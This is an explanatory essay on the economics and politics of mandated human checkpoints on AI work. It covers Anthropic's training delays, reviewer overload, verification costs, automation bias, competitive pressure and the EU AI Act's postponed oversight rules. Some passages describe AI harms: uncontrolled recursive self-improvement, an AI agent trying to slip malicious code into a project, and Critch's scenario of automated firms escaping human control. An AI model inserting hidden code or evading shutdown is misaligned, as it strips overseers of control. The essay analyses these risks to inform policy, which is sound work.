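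Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has adopted two delays, which its chief executive announced on 30 November in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). One postponed *pretraining* of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), said Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. No incident prompted the decision.

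The other delay is an experiment in which Anthropic waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would initially set the wait at 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have estimated how much time such measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the results, which are medians of wide ranges:

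| Waiting period, if kept throughout the period of rapid progress | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research and development continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this postponement.

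Suppose a rule requiring a 60–90-day wait delayed the whole economy's growth path by two months. GDP at any later date would be lower by two months' worth of growth, or about 0.3% if the economy grows 2% a year and 5% if it grows 30%.

Investors seem to have found Anthropic's own measures affordable. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the company's shares rose by about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that shareholders expected a ruinous loss.

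### What a legal requirement would change

No law requires either of Anthropic's delays, and nobody outside the company has to approve anything when the 14 days are up, so neither is a mandated human checkpoint. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, criticized earlier voluntary pauses on similar grounds, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

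Amodei's proposals for legislation would require much of the human oversight that AI research could be subject to. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would also have to give outside evaluators, who would be something like standing operators, roughly the same access as employees. The government would have the power to stop the training, internal use or sale of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Every model would need approval only if the law required someone's decision to end the waiting period.

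A legally required wait would bind a company's domestic rivals too, so a company that complied would lose less ground than one that waited alone. Companies also couldn't shorten the wait in the week when it became most burdensome, which in the example of shrinking generations is when it has the most effect.

A human requirement would be harder to enforce in AI research than in prescribing, where a pharmacy can refuse to fill a prescription without a valid signature. When a laboratory uses its own model to improve the next one, no outsider handles the product. An inspector would need access to the company's computers to know this was happening, so embedded evaluators would be necessary.

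The rule's terms would also be hard to define. Amodei's wait applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", but a company could improve a model in many small steps, none of them significant. Lifland's estimate for the 60–90-day wait generously assumes that the rule covers every incremental improvement from January 2027. Exempting safety research raises a similar problem, because a tool that finds faults in a model's reasoning may also help make the model more capable. Lifland supports letting the government block models, but expects disputed judgement calls because the science of assessing the risks is still poor.

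### Why the strongest safety case is also the most contested

Amodei describes an extreme he calls "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), in which AI models build their successors, and those build theirs, without human intervention or understanding. He believes this may be possible in the near future and that any company that did it would be acting dangerously. A hidden fault in one generation could shape the next, and people might have no chance to catch it. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that capabilities must advance more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

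The danger and the economic gain both come from the feedback loop in which AI systems help build their successors. When a person reviews a system before it helps build the next one, the harm prevented and the time lost may affect everyone, whereas a doctor's review of a prescription affects one patient. Both effects also grow as the loop speeds up. A legislator can't avoid the delay by moving the review to a point where it slows research less, because slowing the loop is a large part of what makes the review useful.

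Even people who agree that the danger is serious disagree about how long to wait. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in June, Anthropic's head of internal research and head of policy called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow the development of frontier models. Amodei now writes that a pause would be neither feasible nor desirable, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown, which he thinks would have to last many years. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) is "very nearly" speechless at the 14-day wait. Häggström likens AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing is to stop the car.

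The cost of a human requirement depends more on its length and form than on whether there is one. A permanent rule that people must do a fixed share of AI research would probably be the most expensive human requirement in the economy once machines could do the rest. A few weeks of review for each new model would cost far less, at least until developing a new generation of models took only weeks. But a 90-day wait that is minor for the economy could erase the entire lead of a company that observed it alone, because the leading American developers are, by Amodei's account, rarely more than a few months apart.

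## How much human time does a checkpoint take, and when does it become a formality?

A check that takes six minutes can hold up work for ten hours if the person who does it is busy enough. Suppose a reviewer can clear ten items an hour on average, and that both the gaps between arrivals and the time each item needs vary at random. In the simplest model from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, the average item then takes

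1/(μ − λ) hours

from arrival to approval, where μ is the number of items the reviewer can clear in an hour and λ is the number that arrive.

| Items arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to approval | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour | 9 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours | 99 |
| 11 | 100% | Keeps growing | Grows by about one an hour |

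Delay rises so steeply because a reviewer can't use idle time on items that haven't arrived yet. If five items arrive together after an idle half-hour, they still have to queue, and a reviewer who is busy 99% of the time has almost no spare time to clear the backlog.

Hiring a second reviewer would cut the ten-hour wait to about eight minutes, but each reviewer would be idle half the time. The employer pays nothing extra if the one reviewer hurries instead. Spending five minutes on each item rather than six cuts the wait to 29 minutes, and spending three cuts it to six minutes. Reviews at a busy checkpoint are therefore under constant pressure to become superficial.

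### When submissions outgrow their reviewers

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the limit as a simple condition. If *V* items arrive in a period, each needs *L* hours of proper review, and the reviewers have *C* hours between them, they can review everything carefully only while

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*.

Beyond that point, some items go unreviewed or all of them get less attention. If the overload persists, Naito argues, review becomes nominal.

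Hiring more reviewers doesn't delay the overload by much. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by ln 2/ln 1.3, or 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load delays it by only 11.4 years. Halving the growth rate to 15% nearly doubles whatever time remains. These figures assume that capacity otherwise stays the same. If better software let reviewers work 30% faster every year, the overload would never come, but Naito expects the boost from such tools to be limited.

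The argument applies best where anyone can submit work and no mechanical test can settle whether it is right. Nothing limits patent applications or scientific papers the way a hospital's caseload limits how many scans its doctors have to read, and both have surged. Naito reports that Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The trade press linked the increase to drafting with AI. Scientists who started using language models increased their output of preprints, papers posted before peer review, by between 24% and 89%. In 2025 arXiv, a large preprint repository, stopped accepting computer-science surveys and position papers that hadn't already passed peer review, and in 2026 it limited each submitter to two papers a month.

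Some reviewers seem to have handed the checking to AI as well. An estimated 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, were written entirely by AI. About one in 20 papers accepted at two other computer-science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented. These figures don't prove that overload caused the lapses, because reviewers with enough time might not look up references either. There is better evidence from patent examiners, who search less and grant more patents when a promotion cuts the hours they get for each application. The patents they grant are also less likely to be valid.

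### One check at the end of a chain

Firms can also save reviewers' time by checking less often. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps that people or machines can do. In an *AI chain*, machines carry out several consecutive steps and a person checks only the last. If a failure at any step means starting the chain again, the expected human time is

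*t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ),

where *t* is the time needed to instruct the machine and check the final result once, and each *q* is the probability that a step succeeds. The next table applies the formula to an invented process with four steps, where *t* is ten minutes.

| Chance that each step succeeds | Check after every step | Check after the second and fourth steps | One check at the end |
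|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 minutes | 80 minutes | 160 minutes |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 99% | 40 minutes | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |

Frequent checks save time when machines are unreliable, because they catch failures early. The firm would do them anyway, so a law requiring them adds no human time. But when machines are reliable, a law requiring a check after every step quadruples the human time and prevents hardly any repeated work.

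Chaining can also make it worthwhile to automate steps that people do faster by hand. Suppose a person could do the middle one of three steps in six minutes, while managing a machine at any single step takes 11 minutes on average (ten minutes per attempt, with a 90% chance of success). Giving the middle step to the person splits the chain, and the whole job then takes 28 minutes of human time, compared with 14 if machines do all three steps and a person checks once. A rule requiring a check after each step raises the all-machine option to 33 minutes, so the firm gives the middle step back to the person. The rule therefore adds checks and also keeps the middle step from being automated.

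Demirer and colleagues tested the model on 872 US occupations. They took each occupation's tasks from O*NET, a US occupational database, and asked a language model to put them in working order. They used records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to identify which tasks people did with AI. Those tasks tended to be next to each other, in runs averaging 1.45 tasks, longer than in about 99.9% of random reshuffles. Occupations whose AI-suitable tasks were more scattered through the workflow used AI for fewer of them. An increase of 0.1 in the measure of scatter, which has a maximum of one, was associated with a fall of 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points in the share of tasks done with AI. This relationship wasn't statistically significant under a stricter definition of suitable tasks.

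The results fit the model, but the data show where people use AI, not where they check its output. The clustering could have other causes, such as neighbouring tasks needing similar skills.

A more serious weakness for checkpoint design is that the model assumes people can recognise failure from the final result, since it has them repeat a chain until it succeeds. A manager reading a polished report may be unable to tell that the software fetched the wrong data three steps earlier. A check at that step could have caught the error while it was still visible, and a law might reasonably require one even though the firm would rather wait until the end.

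### Work that costs more to check than to do

Some results are expensive to check even once. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model around the difference between what machines can do and what people can afford to verify. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking.) They number tasks from 0 to 1 in order of how hard they are to automate. For task *i*,

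cost to automate = *i*/*K*

cost to verify = *w* × *t*/*S*.

Here *K* combines computing power with the knowledge machines can draw on, *w* is the wage, and *S* is the reviewer's stock of experience. The delay *t* is how long it takes to find out whether a result is good, from milliseconds for some programming errors to years for an investment in a start-up. Long delays are costly because the reviewer remains responsible throughout, though an experienced reviewer can often predict the outcome.

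A firm automates a task when automating it costs less than the wage. It can afford to verify the result when verification costs less than a budget *B*, the most the firm will pay for safety. More computing power keeps lowering the cost of automation, but the cost of verification depends on human time and experience, and may even rise if experts become scarce and their wages go up.

In the following example, the wage is 1, the budget is 0.5, and delays are spread evenly from 0 to 1, regardless of how hard a task is to automate. *K* starts at 0.4 and experience at 1.

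| Situation | Worth automating | Affordable to verify | Automated and verifiable | Automated but too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| *K* doubles | 80% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Reviewers also lose a fifth of their experience | 80% | 40% | 32% | 48% |

Catalini and colleagues call the difference between the first two percentages the *measurability gap*. It is only a rough guide to risk, because in the first row the gap is minus 10 points even though a fifth of all tasks are worth automating and too expensive to verify. They acknowledge this and treat the share in the last column as the real source of risk.

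The firm could leave those tasks to people, but it often has little reason to. As with the $8 prescription check, deploying the machine unchecked saves it the whole cost of verification, while others bear much of the harm. Catalini and colleagues write the resulting waste as

*X* = (1 − τ)(1 − *s*)*L*,

where *L* is the amount of machine labour in use, *s* is the share of it that people can verify, and τ measures how closely machines do what people intended. With 1,000 units of machine labour, half of it unverified, and τ at 0.9, 50 units go into output that looks right but isn't. Since the errors take time to surface, measured output can rise in the meantime.

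In the model, people must keep spending time on oversight to maintain τ. If the gap *G* is positive and constant, τ settles at *T*/(*T* + η*G*), where *T* is the share of human time spent on steering and checking, and η is how quickly machines drift from people's intentions. With a gap of 0.4 and an invented η of 1, devoting a tenth of human time to oversight gives a τ of 0.2, and devoting half gives about 0.56.

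The equations organise an argument and don't forecast anything. They take wages, the budget and the growth of computing as given, and their parameters aren't based on data. Part of the conclusion also follows from the model's definition of verification as the checking that still needs a person. Once software learns to do a check, such as running tests on a program, the model counts that check as ordinary machine work. But many results are easy to verify. People can safely use a machine's mathematical proof, for example, without understanding how the machine found it, because checking a proof is much easier than discovering one.

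Firms can also have one AI system check another, which costs less as computing gets cheaper. Catalini and colleagues warn that similar systems share blind spots, so the checker may accept the errors that matter. This is plausible, but they assume the penalty for shared errors is large rather than estimating it.

### Where future reviewers come from

Reviewers usually learn to judge work by first doing it themselves. If machines take over the junior jobs, fewer people get that training, a problem that Catalini and colleagues call the *missing junior loop*. In their model, experience changes at the rate

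*M* + *P* − *dS*,

where *M* is the time people spend on routine work, *P* is the time they spend on deliberate practice, such as simulated cases, and *d* is the rate at which experience fades. If nothing else changes, experience settles at (*M* + *P*)/*d*.

Suppose experience fades by 10% a year, nobody does any deliberate practice, and machines take over half the routine work. Experience eventually halves, which doubles the cost of each check because the cost to verify is inversely proportional to experience. Only half of the decline in experience happens in the first seven years, since people who trained the old way are still at work. A rule requiring an experienced lawyer's signature could therefore seem sustainable long after the supply of future experienced lawyers had begun to shrink. With fewer qualified people, such a rule would also cap output at a lower level.

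The evidence so far concerns jobs more than skills. Catalini and colleagues cite Brynjolfsson and co-authors, who found that demand for entry-level workers has fallen in occupations exposed to AI. That fits the model but doesn't show that reviewers are becoming less capable. Simulated cases might even train people faster than ordinary work does, because a trainee could see in a month rare failures that would take years to come up on the job. However, someone would have to pay for this training, whereas entry-level workers earned a salary while they learned, and a machine can probably also learn any task that a simulator can reproduce perfectly.

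Reviewers also help train their replacements, because each correction a lawyer makes to a machine's draft can become training data. Catalini and colleagues call this the *codifier's curse*. The public may benefit, since a machine that learns from corrections needs fewer of them. But the cases left for people will increasingly be unusual, and new reviewers will have had little practice on easier work.

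### How often do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Even a reviewer with enough time and experience may trust the machine too much. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, covering aviation, medicine and the military, attributed this automation bias largely to how people divide their limited attention (summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, 2026). Recent experiments with doctors show that the effect can be strong but varies a great deal.

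In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's advice. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They followed the advice more often when they found a supporting source among the model's citations, whether the model was right or wrong. When they had answered wrongly and the model was right, they switched to its answer 77% of the time with a supporting source and 34% without one. When they had answered correctly and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 35% of the time with a supporting source and 92% without one.

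The physicians judged for themselves whether a source supported the answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding a citation. It does suggest that reviewers can become much less likely to reject a wrong answer when it comes with convincing support. Explaining the AI's advice may not prevent such errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which advice from a deliberately biased AI system made clinicians less accurate, and showing them a visual explanation of the advice didn't remove the effect.

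Other results are more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists examined cases with and without AI. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. By the trial's strict definition, adopting the model's error did harm in 12 of those 120, or 0.2% of all observations. The overall rate is low largely because the model was rarely wrong; when it was wrong, the rate was one in ten. Nor do these figures show that the pathologists caught the other 108 errors, since they may have been wrong in some of those cases even without AI.

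People can also make decisions worse by overruling a good AI system. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) discusses Vaccaro and co-authors' analysis of more than 100 studies, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them lowered accuracy where the AI was better than the person and raised it elsewhere.

A legally required check may therefore start to reduce accuracy once the machine does the step better than a person, which could be about when the check starts to cost money. The value of the check, *b* in the earlier condition for removing a person, would then be negative. But we can learn little about rare disasters from averages over ordinary decisions, and preventing those disasters may be the main reason for the rule.

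### Can a check stay real?

Lawmakers have often assumed that a person who is present will notice mistakes. Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in 2022 and argued that they ask people to do things that the evidence shows they can't do reliably. According to Wilson and colleagues, he also thought such policies could help agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid blame for the harm. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has since taken a similar view. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026, rejects the idea that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop amounts to meaningful involvement. The committee wants reviewers to have enough information and independence to form their own view. Crick, a UK government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds in *Human rights in the loop* (2026)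 that they also need real power and enough time to act on that view.

A better-designed check might still work despite these criticisms. The research on patent examiners is evidence that time matters. Vaccaro's results suggest that skill does too, since adding a person helped where the person was at least as good as the machine. Independent information can also help. *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (Neely, 2026) describes a human reviewer who stopped an AI agent from slipping malicious code into a public software project. There is less evidence about authority, but a reviewer who can't reject anything can't prevent harm.

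An employer can test whether reviewers are paying attention by planting errors. Airports similarly insert fictitious images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Suppose reviewers handle 10,000 items a month and managers add 100 items with known errors. If the reviewers catch 60, they are probably catching 50% to 70% of errors of that kind, and the test has added only 1% to their work. The employer can't calculate the share of errors caught from ordinary records, because nobody knows how many real errors got through.

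Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert. Naito notes that people are especially likely to miss errors when errors are rare. But the test measures only how well reviewers catch mistakes like the planted ones, and the most dangerous mistakes may be ones nobody thought to plant.

### The cheapest way to comply

A careful check costs more than a careless one, though both produce the same signature. If a reviewer earns $60 an hour, a six-minute review costs $6 and a 30-second glance costs 50 cents. If 9.9 items arrive every hour, switching to glances also cuts the average time to approval, including the wait in the queue, from ten hours to 33 seconds.

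In the terms of Catalini and colleagues' model, a law can require a firm to check work that costs more to verify than *B*, the most the firm is willing to spend, but the law doesn't by itself raise *B*. The firm may buy only as much checking as *B* covers and call that oversight. Liability for the harm could raise *B*, and so could inspectors who tested how many errors reviewers caught.

Some laws have given firms another reason to add a nominal reviewer. A firm may avoid the European data protection rules on *solely* automated decisions by pointing to a human participant. Wilson and colleagues see the same incentive in a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, which excluded systems in which a human played a role. The UK's data protection regulator insists that human input be meaningful, but an outsider can't easily tell how much thought went into an approval. The reviewer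 may still take the blame when something goes wrong. Naito cites Madeleine Elish's term for such a reviewer, a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Checks that have become a formality also distort estimates of what oversight costs. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each item instead of six minutes can approve 12 times as many, so the rule's ceiling on output rises 12-fold. An economist who measured only hours and delays would conclude that the rule now cost little, even if it no longer prevented any harm. The high costs calculated for machine-making, construction and AI research assume that people actually do the checking. A low measured cost could mean either that a rule is well placed or that reviewers have stopped reading what they sign, and an economist can't tell which from payroll records alone.

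## Who gains by removing humans, and can one firm or country hold out?

In the earlier prescription example, the doctor's check costs the company $8 per renewal. Without it, each renewal costs the company $1.50: 50 cents for the machine and $1 for its share of the $10 of harm that the check would have prevented.

Suppose two such companies share a market of 100 renewals a day. If both keep the check, each charges $10 and handles 50 renewals. If only one drops it, that company cuts its price to $9 and wins 80 renewals. If both drop it, competition pushes the price down to $3 and each handles 50 renewals again. The table shows one company's daily profit.

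| | Rival keeps the check | Rival drops the check |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps the check | $100 | $40 |
| Company drops the check | $600 | $75 |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns more without the doctor. Both companies therefore drop the check, and each earns $75 instead of $100. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Customers pay $700 a day less, but the harm that the companies don't pay for rises by $900. Including the companies' combined loss of $50, the net loss to everyone is $250 a day.

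A monopolist would also save money by dropping the doctor, so the incentive exists even without competition. Competition makes it harder to resist, because a company that keeps the doctor loses most of its customers.

A law that binds both companies can remove the incentive to drop the check if the fine is large enough. A company that drops the check while its rival complies earns 80 × ($7.50 − the expected fine per renewal). Once the expected fine exceeds $6.25, that is less than the $100 it would earn by keeping the check. If inspectors catch one unchecked renewal in ten, the fine has to be more than $62.50. Both companies then keep the check and earn $100 each, so they may welcome a rule that also binds their rivals. Anthropic's chief executive similarly wants waiting periods for new AI models written into law.

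But inspectors can verify a signature more easily than a careful review. If the doctor only glances at each renewal, which costs 50 cents, the company's total cost is $2 per renewal and its records look perfect. Both companies then face the same dilemma over whether to review properly.

Two companies might both keep the human check without a law if each expected the other to respond to its removal by dropping the check too. A company that drops the check gains $500 a day until its rival follows, and loses $25 a day after that. If the rival follows the next day, the losses cancel the gain within three weeks. If the rival takes a month to notice, the losses take more than a year and a half to cancel it. A newcomer can also upset the arrangement at any time, and an agreement between competitors to keep an expensive step may break competition law.

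### Traded and local work

A national law binds every company in a country, but companies abroad may still sell to the same customers. How much this matters depends on whether the work can be done from abroad.

Suppose a required check makes a product 10% more expensive than the foreign version. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 5, the domestic industry's sales fall by 38% relative to its foreign rivals', because 1.1⁻⁵ ≈ 0.62. If a service has to be supplied locally, as with childcare or a building inspection, customers can only pay more or buy less. With a price elasticity of demand of 0.5, they buy about 5% less. Both declines grow as machine work gets cheaper. Once the regulated producer's costs are 1.45 times its rival's, as in the earlier example, the traded industry's sales fall by 84% relative to its foreign rivals', while the local industry's sales fall by 17%.

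Legislators can soften the effect by applying a rule to everything sold in the country, wherever it is made. Foreign suppliers then need the check too, so domestic companies are at a disadvantage only in their exports. This works best when someone can verify the check at the point of sale, as a pharmacist can with a prescription. A customs officer can't tell by looking at a machine part whether an engineer approved the design.

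Rules of this kind can even spread. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995), and contrasted it with a race to the bottom, in which governments relax their rules to attract or keep business. Carmakers that had to meet California's strict emission standards had reason to accept similar standards elsewhere. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the law professor Anu Bradford describes the European Union's version. She argues that a jurisdiction can export its standards if it has a large market, capable regulators and a preference for strict rules, if the people or things it regulates can't easily leave, and if companies find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than to make different versions.

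Human checkpoints often do not meet that final condition. A software company that writes a stop function to satisfy Article 14 of the EU's AI Act can include it in every copy at almost no extra cost. But the overseers whom Article 26 requires cost money for every case they watch, so an international bank can choose to employ them only for its European borrowers. The EU's rules may therefore spread systems that people can oversee to other countries without spreading the practice of overseeing them.

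### Does a country that automates slowly lose?

Filippucci and colleagues tested this with their model of AI and trade, which covers 76 countries with 45 industries each and is based on 2019 trade patterns. In the model, companies and households switch suppliers as prices change. Workers can move between industries in the same country, while machines and buildings stay where they are. The economists feed in the productivity gains they expect from AI over ten years, then calculate the change in each country's real income per person.

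In the central scenario, where every country adopts AI at its own pace, income growth in OECD countries rises by between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year. Other scenarios take each country in turn and assume that it uses no AI while all the others do. Cheaper imports raise that country's income, but its exporters and home industries have to compete with foreign companies whose costs have fallen. For most countries, the two effects almost cancel out. The median OECD country still gains about 0.03 percentage points a year, or roughly 0.3% of income after ten years.

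On these figures, a typical country that stands still doesn't become poorer, but it misses nearly all of the gain. The loss of competitiveness is largest for countries that specialise in work that AI strongly affects, such as finance in the United Kingdom or information technology in Israel. Their loss is about 0.2 points a year, a quarter of what they would gain in the central scenario. Exporters of commodities, such as Norway and Australia, also lose more than most, because buyers can easily switch to another country's oil or ore.

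Even Britain or Israel would therefore lose more from forgoing higher productivity than from rivals taking its sales, which makes countries different from the two prescription companies. A treaty binding every country to the same checkpoints would remove the competitive disadvantage, but each government could still make its own citizens richer by dropping a check that blocked a large gain.

The scenario removes AI from the whole economy, which is much more extreme than adding a checkpoint. If a rule blocked a tenth of a gain of 0.8 points a year, the cost would be about 0.08 points a year. More capable AI would raise all of these figures. In the model, nobody becomes unemployed and companies don't move abroad, so it probably understates the political pressure. Even if average incomes rise slightly, a government may find it hard to defend the rule to a shrinking export industry.

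Countries that automate late may lose less if they learn from their trading partners. In a version of the model with strong learning effects, Mexico's gains triple because of its close links with the United States. But learning helps only with problems such as a lack of know-how. A company that knows how to automate a step still can't if the law requires a person.

### How Europe postponed its oversight rules

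The AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems, including those on human oversight, were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Six days before that, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned, to AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices.

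Some press reports still give the old date, August 2026, perhaps because the Act's general starting date didn't change. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release on the final vote, lists the new dates alongside the 2 August 2026 start for most of the Act's provisions.

Businesses had campaigned against the rules for years. In June 2023, more than 150 executives warned that the planned Act could drive innovative companies abroad (Fortune, 2023). In July 2025, the heads of over 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, asked for a two-year "clock-stop" (Euronews, 2025). They argued that the EU's rules threatened industry's ability to "deploy AI at the scale required by global competition" (The Sun Malaysia). The US vice president, JD Vance, had also attacked the EU's regulation as excessive.

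The official case for delay was more practical. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) explained that technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and that member states had been slow to appoint the authorities and testing bodies that would apply them. Companies would have had to comply before anyone had settled how they could show that they complied. The Commission wanted the rules to start once standards or other support were ready, but Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates.

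Some supporters of the law still cited competitiveness. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered it through Parliament, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" so that technology companies would stay in Europe. Her colleague Michael McNamara emphasised legal certainty and preserving the Act's structure. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs calls the law a step "towards a more competitive European Union".

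Opponents objected to both the delay and the way it came about. Within a week of the executives' 2025 letter, 52 organisations and experts urged the Commission to enforce the Act instead of reopening it (EDRi's *Open letter* (2025)). Before the final negotiations, about 40 groups asked lawmakers to reject the Omnibus. They complained that the Commission had produced no impact assessment and that people would lack timely protection from systems such as biometric identification and AI in schools (Amnesty International's *Open Letter*). The Commission had called its changes "technical in nature" and saw no alternatives worth comparing. The EU's data protection authorities accepted that there were practical problems but worried about fundamental rights, and asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency (National Law Review).

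In HOPE's *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), doctors, hospitals, consumer groups and testing bodies oppose Parliament's plan to stop applying the AI Act directly to medical devices, toys and other products. The final law made this change only for machinery.

Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, most centre-right, socialist, liberal and Green members who voted were in favour. Most members of The Left voted against it, and most in the three groups furthest to the right abstained.

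The Omnibus left the core of Article 14 in place, but its temporary delay can create lasting exemptions from the high-risk rules. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a hiring system before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting those rules, provided it doesn't significantly change the design. Companies redesign AI products so often that many of these exemptions may not last long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

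The Commission can also limit some of the Act's duties, including Article 14, for products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection, but this power doesn't cover Article 26's duty to assign competent overseers. For machinery, the Commission must write comparable AI requirements into the separate machinery law by August 2028. That drafting will determine how far people must be able to oversee AI in factory machines, which could matter a great deal once robots are capable.

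Europe's delay is only partial evidence of a race to the bottom. Foreign competition was a large part of the companies' argument, but missing standards would have caused trouble even without foreign rivals. Officials also justified delaying the high-risk rules as a package and didn't single out human oversight as a burden. An oversight rule can evidently be delayed by more than a year without anyone having to argue against oversight itself.

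The official savings don't show that oversight is expensive, either. The Commission expected its whole proposal to save about €297–433 million, and even the higher figure is about 0.002% of the EU's annual GDP. That estimate covers administrative costs and leaves out the productivity gains that a human requirement might block.

### When companies mainly supply each other

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines where this pressure could lead if it reached every industry. In his scenario, companies adopt software to assist their managers, then let it replace them, including the chief executive. Highly automated companies negotiate and deliver faster, so they increasingly trade with one another. Eventually, those in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

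Nobody plans this outcome, and people benefit from cheap goods for a long time. By the time people realise that the companies are pursuing growth in ways that harm humanity, they depend on those companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies go on to use up resources that people need to survive. Critch thinks that replacing any one manager or company would make little difference, because another would soon fill the same role.

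Binder's calculations about a self-supplying industrial core suggest that such a web is physically possible. Critch describes a motive for companies to remove human approval: if a company's suppliers and customers all respond within seconds, taking a day to approve a decision makes it an unattractive partner.

Paul Christiano, who also works on AI alignment, objected in the discussion of Critch's post that the story depends on AI systems failing to do what people want. If companies' AI advisers were faithful and competent, the owners would hear about the danger early and could change course. Critch replied that good advice doesn't get companies to act together. Both prescription companies can foresee the $75 outcome and still end up there. That is a fair answer for companies, but a law that binds everyone can solve their problem, so Critch's story also requires governments to fail.

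Jan Kulveit and co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they couldn't function without them. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can fill all of these roles, people lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed. They may still have votes and legal rights, but losses in one area can weaken their position in others. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has more reason to listen to those companies, which can spend their profits on lobbying for laws that suit them. AI-written news and entertainment could make the change seem natural.

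If Kulveit and co-authors are right, a mandated human checkpoint has a benefit that error rates don't measure, because it keeps production dependent on people who can refuse. Nominal oversight would not give people that leverage. Even a real checkpoint would last only as long as the state was willing to enforce it, and they expect that willingness to erode.

Pensioners show that people can keep their influence without an economic role. They supply little labour, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. But pensioners also have allies among workers, who expect to retire themselves, and people in a fully automated economy might have no such allies. Countries that live on oil are a closer comparison. Many of their governments need little tax from their citizens and give little weight to their wishes. Norway, however, was a democracy long before it found oil, and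 it remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive when a government no longer depends on taxing people's work, but Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries and serve in its army.

People could also keep their influence by owning the machines, directly or through pension funds. This would give them an income without work, though ownership is very unequal and property rights depend on the same governments. Christiano's objection applies here too, since citizens with trustworthy AI advisers might organise better than they do now. Neither Critch nor Kulveit and co-authors show how to calculate how much automation would be too much. Their arguments are a reason to track how many decisions in total still depend on people, but they help little in deciding whether to keep a particular check on loans or refills.

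### What keeps people in place

Companies don't always want to remove people, because they may have to pay for what goes wrong. If courts made the prescription company pay more than $7.50 of the $10 of harm, keeping the doctor would be cheaper even if no rule required it. Liability also has an advantage over a fixed requirement, because it lets a company drop a check that prevents very little harm.

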